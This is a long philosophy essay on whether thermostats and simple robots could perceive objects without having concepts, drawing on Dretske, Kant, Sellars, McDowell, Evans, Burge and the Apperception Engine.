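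Blindsight doesn't show that robots feel nothing. We know about blindsight because the patients have other experiences, remember what seeing was like and can tell us that it is missing. A robot that avoids obstacles without reporting any experience hasn't reported that it has none. The patients have also lost a particular brain area and its connections to many others, so we can't tell from blindsight whether their vision lacks a link to concepts, as Evans would say, or a broadcast, a higher-order thought or a loop between brain areas. If Phillips is right, these cases don't count against the claim that registration is enough for experience, but they don't support it either, because a dim experience in a human brain may depend on much more than registration.

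In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem* (2025), the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert imagines Bob, who is totally deaf and wears glasses that display a written description of every sound. Bob answers when people talk to him, remarks on noisy motorbikes and recognises songs on the radio, but he hears nothing. Schubert concludes that Bob lacks auditory experience because he gets facts about sounds without the sensory patterns the glasses extracted them from. He proposes that a robot would have felt experience if its working memory kept its symbolic descriptions tied to the sensory patterns they came from as those patterns changed, but not if it used only the descriptions.

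By this distinction, the tracking robot's registration seems to be unfelt, since its program can discard the picture once it has updated the record. But Bob's case shows only that someone can use information about sounds without *hearing* them. He gets that information by reading, which he experiences. To conclude that a robot with the right kind of working memory would feel something, we need a further reason to think that tying descriptions to sensory patterns produces feeling. Chalmers's question about processing applies here too.

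### Indicators and living bodies

No theory of consciousness is generally accepted, so Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew on several in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They derived 14 properties from these theories and proposed that the more of them a machine has, the better a candidate it is for consciousness. The properties include loops in perceptual processing, a workspace with limited capacity, monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise, flexible pursuit of competing goals, and a model of how the system's own actions change what it senses. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these properties. Many of the same researchers developed the method further in *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025).

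The thermostat has none of these properties. Its loop runs through the room, not through any perceptual processing, and it has only one goal. The avoiding robot does little better. The tracking robot predicts its next reading and rejects readings that don't fit, and if it turns its camera it must allow for its own movement, so it has simple versions of perhaps three of the 14 properties. That count can't be treated as a score, because the properties don't carry equal weight, and whether a few lines of code count as monitoring is the small-network problem again. Still, the approach gives a reason, independent of how intelligent either device looks, to rank the tracking robot above the thermostat.

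Butlin and colleagues adopt the working hypothesis that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects this view in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), arguing that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. A brain's most basic task is to keep its body alive, partly by predicting and regulating the body's internal condition. Seth thinks emotions and the basic feeling of being alive come from this regulation. He also doubts that what a brain computes can be separated from what it is made of, the way a program can be separated from the computer that runs it, because living cells continually rebuild themselves as they work.

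Seth doesn't claim to have proved that only living things are conscious, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things. His view is easier to support for hunger and fear, which have obvious connections with staying alive, than for seeing a grey wall, where it is less clear why a metabolism should be needed. If he is right, giving the tracking robot a workspace and better monitoring would raise its score on Butlin and colleagues' list without bringing it any closer to feeling. A thermostat regulates a temperature, as a living body does, but its survival doesn't depend on that temperature.

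## Whether there can be awareness of objects without concepts

Gareth Evans thought that perception becomes conscious only in a creature that thinks and applies concepts. Dretske, by contrast, argued before he worked on information that a person can see a thing without believing anything about it, and so without applying any concept to it. If he was right, one requirement of the middle position is met.

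### Simple seeing

Suppose Anna looks straight at her keys on a cluttered table, doesn't notice them, and goes out to search the car for them. On Dretske's view, she may well have seen the keys, although she believes they weren't on the table. He called this non-epistemic seeing in *Seeing and Knowing* (1969), and later simple seeing. *Dretske on seeing*, a post on a PhilPapers forum, quotes his definition. A person sees a thing in this way if she visually differentiates it from its immediate surroundings, which means it looks some way to her and looks different from its surroundings. Anna wouldn't see a grey moth on grey bark in this way, even though light from the moth reaches her eyes.

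Butterfill explains in *Lecture 03* that Dretske's main test for simple seeing is that it doesn't matter how we describe the thing seen. If the woman at the bus stop is the new headteacher, anyone who sees the woman sees the new headteacher, whether he knows it or not. Belief is different, because he can believe that the woman is cold without believing that the headteacher is. The test shows that seeing a thing doesn't depend on how one thinks of it. But kicking a ball also passes the test, and so does registering a box. If the box in front of the avoiding robot is the one the postman left, the robot registers the box the postman left.

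*Dretske on non-epistemic seeing* (2017) separates two claims that Dretske made together, that we can see things without having concepts of them and that we can see things without noticing them. It argues against the second, as Dretske defended it. Anna does not notice her keys, while a baby staring at the same keys notices them but presumably has no concept of a key. The middle position depends only on cases like the baby's, so it could still be true if Anna never saw her keys at all.

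Some robots segment a scene by dividing the camera's picture into regions and treating each one as a separate thing. Suppose the brightness readings along part of one row are 100, 100, 110, 150, 160 and 160. The differences between neighbours are 0, 10, 40, 10 and 0, so the robot's program puts a boundary where the difference is 40. If the boundaries from many rows join into a closed outline, the program treats whatever is inside as one region. A dark box against a pale wall therefore gets its own region, but a pale box doesn't, because its brightness is too close to the wall's.

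Whether this robot sees the box depends on what "looks different" means. If it means only that the system responds differently to the box and the wall, then the robot sees the box, but seeing is just registration that includes an outline. Dretske's definition requires the box to look some way *to* someone. Once we know there is a subject, we can use the definition to determine which things it sees, but we can't use it to determine whether the robot is a subject.

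Dretske didn't intend it to. According to the passage Butterfill quotes, an event is seeing rather than hearing because of the intrinsic character of the events in us that carry the information. In *Sensation and Perception*, Dretske (1981) also complained that psychologists obscure the distinctive role of sensory experience by treating seeing, recognising and classifying as stages of one continuous process of handling information. He wanted to separate experience from concepts, and took it for granted that the people and animals he discussed had experience.

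### Kant's house and Kant's animals

Kant describes a case much like the baby's. The *Jäsche Logic* (1800), a textbook that Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled from Kant's lecture notes, mentions someone who sees a house in the distance without knowing what houses are for. He has the same object before him as a person who knows it is a dwelling, but he has only an *intuition* of it (Kant's word for a representation of a particular thing), while the other person has both an intuition and a concept.

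The man lacks the concept of a house, but he presumably has concepts of walls, size and distance. He may well take the house to be a solid thing that will still be there if he turns away. The passage therefore supports the claim that someone can see a house without having the concept of a house, but not the stronger claim that a creature without any concepts could see one.

The same book lists seven grades of cognition. The first is representing something, and the second is representing it consciously. The third is being acquainted with it, which means representing it as the same as other things or different from them. The fourth is being acquainted with it "with consciousness", which Kant calls cognising it. The last three involve understanding and reason. According to the book, animals are acquainted with objects but don't cognise them. Golob warns against relying too heavily on this remark,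 because it comes from a compilation, but he finds it consistent with passages Kant wrote himself.

In *Animals and Objectivity*, McLear takes the extra consciousness to be awareness of what makes things alike or different. Kant made a similar distinction in 1762. A dog tells meat from bread because they affect it differently and so make it do different things, but it doesn't recognise what the difference is. McLear compares this with people who reliably sort newly hatched chicks by sex but can't fully explain how. These people are still aware of the chicks, and not just of their own sensations.

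He gives another example from tests for colour blindness, in which a numeral made of coloured dots appears among dots of other colours. A person could use the colour to pick out the numeral without thinking of it as a property that the numeral has and other things might share. If so, an animal could also use an object's features to pick it out without being able to attribute those features to it.

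Kant's account of the dog would nearly fit a thermostat, since different states of the coil also lead to different actions. But Kant wrote that different *representations* drive an animal to different actions. He also rejected Descartes's view that animals are machines, saying instead that they act in accordance with representations. He therefore seems to have thought that having a representation involves more than being in a state that is caused by a stimulus and causes a movement.

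In May 1789, Kant wrote to his former student Marcus Herz about a manuscript by the philosopher Salomon Maimon. Stepanenko, in *Correspondence between Kant, Maimon and Herz*, points out that the correspondence contains one of Kant's few written comments on animal cognition. Kant considers what would be left if his sensory data never came together in one self-conscious mind as representations of an object. He wouldn't know that he had the data, and to him as a knower they would be nothing. But if he imagines himself as an animal, association could still connect the data in an orderly sequence, and they could affect his feelings and desires.

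A smell that makes a dog hungry and brings it to the kitchen is clearly something to the dog, though it may be nothing to the dog *as a knower*. Kant even allows, for the sake of argument, that such a creature might be conscious of each representation separately without being conscious of how they belong together. Stefanie Grüne takes the letter to show that animals have a kind of consciousness too weak for intuition. McLear replies that Kant thinks consciousness comes in degrees and elsewhere mentions intuitions that aren't conscious at all. The letter seems to leave both readings open.

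### What "object" means in the dispute

Kant says that an object is something whose concept unites the various parts of an intuition. Many readers conclude that, on his view, animals can't perceive objects because they have no concepts. McLear and Golob disagree, and Golob argues that the dispute depends on an ambiguity in the word "object".

In the most demanding sense, perceiving an object means representing it as having general properties that imply other facts and that anyone else who looked at it should also find. Everyone in the dispute agrees that Kant's ox can't perceive the door of its stall in this sense.

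In another sense, someone perceives an object only if she represents the difference between seeing coexisting things one after another and seeing something change. She may see the roof of a house before the basement, although they exist at the same time. If she watches a ship drift downstream, she sees its positions in the order in which it occupied them. Golob accepts that animals can't represent this difference either.

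But he thinks animals do perceive objects as distinct from their own states, because they experience them as being in space. A predator hunting a fish sees it at some distance and from an angle that changes as the predator moves. A dog can feel a pain in its foot, but not from any angle. If the predator had only sensations, some feature of them would have to stand in for distance, perhaps a brightness or warmth that increased as the fish came nearer. But many predators judge distances and angles very finely, and there would have been no reason for equally fine sensations of warmth to evolve. Golob finds it much simpler to suppose that predators see the fish as being some distance away.

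Golob's account of the predator is simpler, provided the predator has experience at all. The avoiding robot's readings are also organised by distance and direction and change as it moves, but we can't tell from this whether it experiences the space around it. Golob's argument helps us choose between two accounts of what an animal's experience is like, but the robot may have no experience.

On McLear's account, animals also perceive particular things, but in a limited way. They lack the concept of a substance, so they can't represent redness as belonging to something. They may still see redness and roundness together, as one continuous patch in a particular place. They also lack the concept of a cause, so they can't use causes to work out that the rose blooming today is the green vine that grew last week. Instead, they pick things out by whether the parts stay together and move along a continuous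 path. There may be no answer to whether an animal sees a rock and the plant growing on it as one thing or two. McLear calls such perceptions "objective even if not objectual".

McLear and Golob also discuss whether an animal's perception can be wrong. Grey parrots are subject to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. Golob argues that anyone who explains this illusion in humans as a misrepresentation should explain it the same way in parrots. McLear doubts that Kant would explain even the human case this way, because Kant says error occurs only in judgement. On McLear's reading, seeing a rock just puts the animal in perceptual contact with the rock, and the rock then determines whether a belief about it would be correct.

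If McLear is right, a creature could be aware of an object without being in a state that has accuracy conditions of its own. That makes awareness simpler in one respect but no easier to find in a machine. For McLear, being in touch with a rock means having it present to one's consciousness, which takes more than a causal connection between the rock and a sensor.

### A doctor who could copy but not recognise

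Kant's observer had never learned what houses are for, but people can also lose the ability to recognise familiar things by sight. In *Associative Visual Agnosia* (1971), the neurologists Alan Rubens and Frank Benson described a 47-year-old doctor who lost this ability after an illness damaged his brain. When they showed him a stethoscope, he described a long cord with a round thing at the end and asked whether it could be a watch. He didn't know what was on his plate until he tasted it. But he recognised objects immediately when he touched them, so he hadn't forgotten what they were.

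He could see the things he failed to recognise. He made excellent copies of drawings of a pig, a bird and a locomotive, but afterwards he thought the pig might be a dog and the bird might be a stump. He could match identical objects, match drawings whose subjects he couldn't identify, and tell apart complicated patterns that differed only slightly. But he couldn't sort objects into groups such as food and clothing unless he identified them first. Patients with another disorder, apperceptive agnosia, can't even copy or match simple shapes.

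The doctor could no longer see a stethoscope as a stethoscope, but he apparently still saw it as one thing. He could ask whether it was a watch only because he thought he was looking at something whose kind he didn't know. When he touched an object and recognised it, he presumably thought it was the same thing he had just been looking at. A machine that sorts fruit by colour, by contrast, assigns each apple to a kind but doesn't keep track of individual apples.

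His sight wasn't otherwise normal. He did much worse when the examiner covered part of an object, which suggests that he had some trouble putting its parts together. He also had language and concepts acquired over a lifetime, and he used several of those concepts to describe the stethoscope. His case is good evidence that awareness of a thing as an object doesn't depend on recognising its kind by sight, but not that anyone could be aware of an object without concepts.

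### The argument that awareness needs concepts

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars denied that there can be awareness of objects without concepts. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he wrote that all awareness, even of particular things, "is a linguistic affair".

1. To be aware of something is to take it to be some way, for example green.
2. To take something to be green is to make a claim that one may have to justify.
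3. Only someone with concepts can make such claims, and people acquire concepts by learning a language.
4. So a creature without language isn't aware of anything.

Sellars's example of John, who works in a necktie shop, helps explain the third step. John has always judged the colour of ties in daylight. When the shop gets electric lighting, he calls a blue tie green, and a neighbour takes him outside to show him his mistake. He learns to say that the tie only *looks* green indoors. Sellars concluded that to have the concept of green, a person must know the conditions in which things look the colour they are, so nobody can have the concept of green without having other concepts too.

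Most people who disagree with Sellars object to step 1. Dretske argued that one can see a tie without taking it to be anything, even though taking it to be green requires a concept. Sellars granted that babies and animals have sensations and respond to differences, but he denied that this amounts to awareness in the sense relevant to knowledge. In *Mental Events* (1981), he allowed that animals without language have representational states.

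Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994), compared a person with a piece of iron and a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees something red. Iron rusts in wet places and not in dry ones, so it too responds reliably to a difference in its surroundings. A person who says "That's red" may respond no more reliably than the parrot, but she understands what her words imply, such as that the thing is coloured and not green, and what would justify them, such as its being scarlet. The parrot can't use its words as reasons or draw conclusions from them.

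The thermostat is like the parrot in this comparison, since closing its contact isn't a claim that the room is cold. So Brandom's argument works against the claim that a thermostat has the concept of cold because it responds to cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a very undemanding view on which a thinker has the concept of an *F* if it can tell *F*s from other things. The thermostat would have a concept on this view if the view weren't limited to thinkers.

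But the parrot may still differ from the iron in a way that matters. Brandom distinguishes *sapience*, which involves understanding and reasons, from *sentience*, being awake and able to sense things. He accepts that animals such as cats are sentient, and a piece of iron isn't. The parrot may therefore see the red thing without the concept *red*, as the middle position requires.

John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), argues from the way experience supports belief.

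1. A person's experience gives her reasons for her beliefs, and doesn't merely cause them.
2. Only something with conceptual content can be a reason for a belief.
3. So a person's experience has conceptual content.
4. Only someone with the relevant concepts can have an experience with conceptual content.
5. So a creature without concepts can't have experience of this kind.

An example shows why McDowell accepts the first two steps. If a pill made people believe that it's raining, it might excuse their belief, but it wouldn't be a reason for it. Seeing the rain is a reason, and McDowell thinks this is because what one sees, *that it's raining*, is already something one could believe. If experience were only an unstructured effect of the world on the senses, then like the pill, it might excuse a belief but couldn't justify it. McDowell follows Sellars in using "Myth of the Given" for the idea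 that such an effect could justify a belief.

Hanna (2011), in *The Myth of the Given and the Grip of the Given*, replies that this criticism is aimed at the view that experience is raw sensation waiting for the mind to organise it, which defenders of nonconceptual content don't hold. They say that experience already represents things around the perceiver without depending on concepts. If they are right, McDowell has to show that this kind of representation can't support a belief either.

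Christopher Peacocke argues that there can be awareness of objects without concepts. On his view, part of having the concept *square* is being ready to call something square when it looks a certain way, and it can look that way to someone who lacks the concept. Someone who calls a tile square because it looks that way therefore has a good reason to do so. Bill Brewer objects that the person must also *appreciate* that the tile's look is a reason, and he thinks only a conceptual experience explains how she can.

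Even if Brewer's argument succeeds, it isn't clear what follows for animals. The argument starts from people who have beliefs and can give reasons for them. A newborn baby may have no beliefs that need justifying, so step 1 may not apply to it. McDowell himself accepts that we share with other animals a capacity to respond to features of our surroundings. His conclusion is about experience that can justify beliefs, and defenders of the middle position can give up that kind of experience and keep a simpler one.

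### Seeing more than one has concepts for

The best-known argument for nonconceptual content is that people can see more shades than they have concepts for. Suppose a person can see the difference between two chips of slightly different reds when they are side by side, but the only concept she has for either color is *red*. McDowell replies that she can think of each as "*that* shade" while she is looking at it, even if she didn't have the concept beforehand.

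According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that a concept must be usable more than once. If someone takes the chips away and shows her one a minute later, she may not know which one it is. So her concept of "that shade" can't be a lasting ability to recognise it, although she saw the shade perfectly well. Brewer responds by weakening the requirement that she recognise the shade again. Another objection is that she has to see the shade before she can point to it in thought, so seeing it can't depend on pointing to it.

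Learning raises a similar problem. A child seems to acquire the concept *red* partly by seeing red things. If she couldn't see them in the relevant way without already having the concept, it's hard to explain how she could learn it. One would probably have to say she was born with it.

Neither argument directly concerns a creature without any concepts. The person with the chips has many concepts, even if she lacks some that she would need to describe exactly what she sees. And even if she can form a concept for every shade she sees, as McDowell replies, it doesn't follow that she needs the concept in order to see the shade.

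Peacocke has come to think the most important argument comes from babies and animals. They seem able to see a brown tree against green grass much as we do, but they lack the concepts we would use to describe it. If we share this kind of perception with them, at least part of the content of our experience is also nonconceptual.

The argument depends on how much having a concept requires. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks babies already have a simple concept of an object, which they use to work out what will happen behind a screen. But Gareth Evans held that someone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. He called this the generality constraint. Hutto, in *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*, discusses a baby that can represent a glass in front of it, and its mother behind it when it hears her voice, but can't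 represent the glass as being behind it. Such a baby fails the constraint, yet it seems to represent both.

### Creatures with no concepts at all

Philosophers who accept nonconceptual content disagree about whether a creature could have it without having any concepts. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Peacocke rejected the view that it could, which he called the Autonomy Thesis. He argued that a state is about the space around a creature only if the creature can build up a picture of its surroundings and recognise places when it returns to them. To do this, the creature has to keep track of its own changing position, which Peacocke thought it could do only if it had at least a rudimentary concept of itself.

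José Luis Bermúdez (1994) replied that a creature can keep track of where it is without such a concept. Peacocke at first answered that he had meant only one type of nonconceptual content, his "scenario content", which specifies what surfaces are at each point around the perceiver and their colours and orientations. As Hutto explains, Peacocke allowed that a simpler type might exist without concepts. By 2002 he had accepted Bermúdez's point for objective spatial content too.

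The tracking robot illustrates Bermúdez's point. It starts at the 0 m mark in a corridor, detects a chair 3 m ahead, and records the chair's position as 3 m. It then drives 1 m forward and detects a chair 2 m ahead. It adds its own position to the new reading, gets 1 + 2 = 3 m, and so identifies the place as the one it recorded earlier. It needs a number for its own position, but not the thought "*I* have moved", since the same program could instead use the position of a trolley carrying the camera.

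The example makes it plausible that a creature could meet Peacocke's requirements without a concept of itself. But it also raises doubt about whether they are enough for awareness. If addition and a stored number can satisfy the requirements, a creature could presumably satisfy them without experiencing a world.

In *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, Bermúdez and Macpherson defend the Autonomy Thesis while accepting one of their opponents' main premises. On this premise, having a concept involves appreciating reasons, and only creatures with language can do so, because giving reasons means putting them into words. Animals without language therefore have no concepts. But we still have to explain much of what these animals do by how they represent their surroundings, so their representations must be nonconceptual. Sellars and Brandom could accept that these animals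 lack concepts, but they would have to resist the claim that explaining their behavior requires appealing to representations.

Bermúdez and Macpherson also reject Evans's condition on conscious experience. They suggest that perceptual information becomes an experience when it is available in a form that can directly guide action, partly by presenting things in relation to the perceiver. They admit that this isn't sufficient, since a sleepwalker can find his way around a house, apparently without being conscious of it. They propose adding that the states must belong to a continuous point of view over time, connected with the rest of the creature's mental life, but they leave the details for a fuller theory.

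### Why these arguments help a dog more than a thermostat

A thermostat has some of the features that philosophers use to distinguish perception from thought. Perception is finer-grained than our concepts, and the curvature of a thermostat's coil similarly varies continuously with temperature. When we see how far away a chair is, we don't see the distance in metres or feet. The coil likewise doesn't measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

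Dretske's distinction between analogue and digital information also applies to the thermostat. A signal carries a fact in digital form if it carries no information about the thing beyond what follows from that fact, and in analogue form if it carries more. Suppose a perfectly reliable thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. The closed contact carries only the information that the room is below 20. The coil's curvature carries that information and also the more specific information that the room is at 17. Defenders of nonconceptual content say that perception is analogue and belief is digital, but this does not imply that the coil perceives and the contact believes.

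These features show that a state isn't a thought, but they can support a claim about the content of experience only if we already have reason to think that the state is an experience. We have some reason to think this about a dog's visual states, because its eyes and brain are similar to ours and share an evolutionary origin with them, and because it uses sight for many of the same purposes. If we see a tree without relying on concepts, it's reasonable to think that the dog sees it in a similar way. We can't extend this reasoning to a thermostat, because it has no sensory system that resembles ours.

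The argument from behaviour doesn't show that a thermostat is aware of objects either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument depends on the assumption that we can't explain in non-psychological terms what babies and animals do. A dog that has lost sight of a rabbit may run round a hedge to meet it, or stop to sniff the ground, and we seem to need to say where the dog takes the rabbit to be to explain this. We can explain what a thermostat does by describing only its coil, the coil's temperature and the contact.

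Even when psychologists attribute nonconceptual content to a state, the state may not involve awareness. In David Marr's theory of vision, early stages of processing represent places where the brightness of an image changes sharply, as the segmenting robot does when it finds the edge of a box. Most people lack the concepts needed to describe these representations, and they aren't aware of them either. McDowell thinks these states have content only in an "as if" sense, whereas many cognitive scientists take the content literally. Both sides can agree that a person isn't aware of everything her visual system represents.

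The tracking robot is harder to classify than the thermostat. We explain its mistakes about a hidden ball by comparing its record with where the ball really is. This gives us some reason to say that the record has content, even if the robot has no concept of a ball. But it is reasonable to think a dog sees the ball because dogs are similar to us, and the robot lacks that similarity. Its record could be conscious, like the dog's view of the ball, or unconscious, like an early stage of our own vision.

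## What it takes to understand something as an object

Step 3 of the argument for the middle position is that the system has no concept of an object. This is easy to accept for a thermostat, but the tracking robot keeps one record for each thing and continues to update it while the thing is out of sight. Philosophers have often described the concept of an object in similar terms. We need to know what else the concept requires to decide whether step 3 is true of the robot.

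### Features and things

In *Individuals* (1959), the philosopher P. F. Strawson discussed sentences such as "it is raining" and "there is gold here", which report that a feature is present somewhere without picking out any particular thing. If it rains in the morning and again in the evening, nobody wonders whether the same rain has come back, but we can ask whether a cat that comes into the garden in the evening is the same one that came in the morning.

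Strawson imagined a game in which a child says "cat" whenever a cat is in view. The child could play it perfectly while treating cat as we treat rain, as something there can be more of or that can appear again. To think of cats as particular things, the child has to distinguish the same cat appearing again from another cat appearing.

If a thermostat's closed contact means anything, it means something like "cold here". When the room cools, warms up and cools again, there is no fact about whether the same cold has returned, so the thermostat isn't failing to detect one. The avoiding robot's states amount to "blocked on the left" or "clear ahead". These also indicate features at locations, though many at once. There is a fact about whether the box on the left is the one that was there before, but the robot's states don't depend on it. The tracking robot has to choose between "the same again"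 and "another" whenever it adds a reading to an old record or opens a new one.

### The same ball, or another one like it

The robot uses speed as well as resemblance to decide whether a ball is one it has already recorded. If a ball rolls at 0.5 m/s behind a sofa 1 m wide, it should come out after 2 seconds. If a ball of the same size comes out after half a second, it would have had to travel at 2 m/s to be the same ball, so the program opens a new record. Both records now list the same size, but the first still gives a position behind the sofa. The program therefore does distinguish, in a limited way, between the same ball and a similar one.

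To re-identify a ball by tracking its path, a robot has to know roughly where the ball went. If the robot is off overnight and finds a ball under the table in the morning, it has no path to use in working out whether this is the same ball. Strawson pointed out that people re-identify things after long gaps partly by their places, and recognise places by the things in them. A robot with a map could do this for a sofa, but hardly for a ball that anyone might have kicked.

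A person in that position can think that this may or may not be yesterday's ball. The tracking robot cannot represent this uncertainty, because it must either continue the old record or open a new one. Some trackers do assign a probability to each possibility, and such a tracker would come closer to treating whether this is the same ball as a fact it might not know.

We can easily credit a system with more than its behaviour shows. Grush imagines that scouts from a bee colony find a hollow log, and that experimenters replace it with a similar log before the colony moves. The bees move into the new one. Their behaviour gives us no reason to think that they needed the original log rather than any log like it in that place, although we would naturally say that they wanted the original because the scouts' information came from it.

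### Existing while nobody perceives it

A robot that keeps a record of a hidden ball may or may not be allowing for the ball to exist unperceived, depending on why its program keeps the record. One program might delete any record that has gone 3 seconds without a match. Another might check whether anything stands between the camera and where the ball should be. Both would keep the record of a ball that spends 2 seconds behind a sofa.

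Only the second program treats a hidden object differently from one that is gone. When a soap bubble bursts in the open, the second program deletes its record at once, because nothing blocks the camera's view and the camera detects no bubble. The first program keeps the record for 3 seconds. If a ball stops behind the sofa for a minute, the first program deletes its record and the second keeps it.

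Gareth Evans thought this difference was essential. In "Things Without the Mind" (1980), a commentary on Strawson, he argued that thinking of something as existing unperceived requires at least a simple theory of perception, in which what a person perceives depends on both what is there and where the person is. Such a theory explains why a person isn't now perceiving a thing that still exists.

Evans was responding to Strawson's thought experiment about a creature that can only hear. If a tune stops and starts again, the creature has no basis for saying that the tune continued unheard. Strawson added a constant background tone, the "master-sound", whose pitch varies. The tune is loud when the tone is at a certain pitch, fades as the pitch moves away, and returns when the pitch moves back. The creature could then treat pitch like position, and think of the tune as continuing at a "place" it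 had left. Evans doubted that a substitute for space was enough to make sense of a tune continuing unheard.

The second program meets a modest version of his demand, since it uses the camera's position to calculate what the camera can detect. It does this only to determine which records to keep or delete, so whether it has anything that deserves to be called a theory remains open.

### How a thing looks and how it is

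Someone who understands a thing as an object can also recognize that it may not be as it appears. The tracking robot again has a small part of this ability, because the position it records for a ball can differ from the camera's reading. But it combines every reading with a prediction in the same way and doesn't treat any particular reading as misleading.

Grush discusses a case in which a person sees a tomato in an angled mirror without realising there is a mirror. The tomato seems to be in a place where, by chance, there is another tomato exactly like it. The philosopher John Campbell argued that Gareth Evans would have to deny that she can think about the tomato she sees, because she is wrong about where it is. Grush replies that Evans required only that she be *able* to find out where it is.

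If the tracking robot sees a ball in a mirror, it will record a ball on the far side of the wall. It could be built to detect the mistake when its bumper touches the glass, and then to correct the position of everything it sees in that part of the picture. It would then have the ball's apparent position, its actual position, and a reason for the difference. A robot without this correction would have only the apparent position.

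### Recombining thoughts

Gareth Evans's generality constraint, which the baby with the glass failed to meet, requires that a thinker be able to recombine the parts of her thoughts. She must be able to think of anything she can think about as having any property she has a conception of, unless the combination makes no sense, such as a prime number being asleep. Evans reasoned that thinking that *a* is *F* uses two separate abilities, one for thinking of *a* and one for thinking of something as *F*, and that each can be used in other thoughts. Someone who can think of three things and four properties would use these seven abilities to think twelve such thoughts.

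The tracking robot seems to meet the constraint easily. Any of its records can contain any position, speed and size, so if it can record that the ball is moving and the box is at rest, it can also record the reverse. But a spreadsheet meets the constraint for the same reason. The avoiding robot does too, since it can combine any direction with any distance, although its states are about places and not particular things. The constraint therefore doesn't distinguish features from things as Strawson does.

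Evans offered the Generality Constraint as a condition that a state must meet to be a thought, not as a test for which machines think. He asked whether the subject can *entertain* the thoughts formed by recombining its concepts. The robot records a value only when its readings or predictions produce it. It can't suppose that the ball is where the box is, deny it, or wonder about it. So the robot formally satisfies the constraint but lacks the abilities that the constraint was about.

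### Whether the requirements ask too much

Burge argues that philosophers in this tradition over-intellectualise perception by requiring a perceiver to represent for itself the general conditions that make perceiving objects possible, such as what makes something the same body as before. He replies that psychologists have good evidence that animals and infants without language perceive, and even form beliefs based on perception.

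One view Burge criticizes is what Gareth Evans called Russell's Principle, that to think about a particular thing, a subject must be able to distinguish it from all others. Evans defended it against the "photograph model", which says that a thought is about whatever caused it in the right way, as a photograph is of whatever was in front of the camera. Burge objects that a person can think about someone just by using a name, without knowing anything that distinguishes its bearer. Grush answers that this conflates referring to someone in words with thinking about them. Someone who repeats a name from a conversation in a language she doesn't understand may refer to its bearer, but we wouldn't credit her with a belief about him.

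Grush also points out that the ability Evans required can be simple. Someone who can see a thing and locate it in space can already distinguish it from everything else. The principle is therefore much easier for an animal to meet than a demand for a description or definition.

As Grush presents it, the over-intellectualising charge concerns a passage in which Evans discusses how we interpret one another. A visitor tells a receptionist that she wants to make a complaint, and the receptionist says, "Then you want to see Mr. X." The visitor may never have heard of Mr. X, but the receptionist attributes the wish to her because seeing him would achieve what she wants. Evans thought we similarly attribute thoughts about an object to people who can't single it out, because we know the object is the source of their information. Burge read the passage as making perceptual belief depend on understanding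 language. Grush replies that in Evans's account theorists do the interpreting, and the subject needn't do any.

Grush is right about the passage, but his reply answers only part of the charge. Russell's Principle and the generality constraint are requirements on the thinker, not on anyone describing her. Russell's Principle is a modest requirement if the thinker only has to be able to locate things. The generality constraint is still demanding, and Burge can reasonably deny that a frog must meet it to see a fly.

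Evans thought that perception supplies information whose content is less than a thought about a particular thing. A photograph of a red ball on a yellow cube has the content that *something* red and round is on *something* yellow and cubic. The photograph is still *of* a particular ball, because we judge how well the camera worked by comparing the photograph with that ball. Burge finds this inconsistent, since a content that doesn't single out a ball can't be accurate or inaccurate about that particular ball. Grush answers that Evans was assessing the camera and not the content. A witness's report that "X handed the loot to Y" may correctly describe many crimes, but we judge his reliability by comparing the report with the crime he saw.

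This gives the middle position one of its clearer forms. In Evans's sense, the avoiding robot's readings could be *of* the box in front of it even if nothing in them stands for it. But a photograph can be *of* a ball in the same sense, so having readings *of* the box doesn't by itself make the robot aware of anything.

Burge and Evans disagree much less if Burge is talking about perceiving a thing and Evans about thinking of it. A frog could perceive a fly without being able to think about it, and step 3 could be true of an animal that perceives objects. Two disagreements remain. Burge denies that even thought requires the ability to single out its object, and Evans holds that perception without thought isn't conscious. The line between perceiving and understanding also isn't entirely clear, because Burge thinks vision can represent something *as* a bounded, cohesive body. If it can, some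 of what step 3 denies may already belong to perception.

### A program that invents hidden objects

Richard Evans's Apperception Engine is a working system in which some of these requirements can be examined. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program receives a series of sensor readings and looks for a theory that explains them. The paper's running example has two sensors, *a* and *b*, each of which can be on or off, and some of the readings are missing.

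| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| *b* | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

In one theory, each sensor cycles through three hidden states, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. A sensor is on in states 1 and 2 and off in state 3. If *a* starts in state 2 and *b* in state 1, the theory reproduces every reading in the table. It also fills the gaps by implying that both sensors were on at step 1, *a* was off at step 5, *b* was off at step 9, and both will be on at step 10.

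Another theory invents a hidden object. It adds a third sensor, *c*, which nobody can read, and arranges the three in a ring so that *a* is to the left of *b*, *b* is to the left of *c*, and *c* is to the left of *a*. At each step, every sensor takes on the state that its left neighbour had at the step before. The readings follow if *a* and *b* start on and *c* starts off:

| Step | *a* | *b* | *c* (hidden) |
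|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

A third theory posits three hidden cells, two black and one white, which never change. The sensors move from cell to cell, and each is on in a black cell and off in the white one.

All three theories explain the same readings and give the same predictions, so the program chooses the shortest. It measures length by adding the number of starting facts to the number of basic statements in the rules. The theory with hidden states has 4 starting facts and 6 rules of two statements each, for a total of 16. The theory with a hidden sensor has 6 starting facts and 2 rules of three statements each, for a total of 12. The theory with hidden cells totals 17, so the program chooses the one with the hidden sensor.

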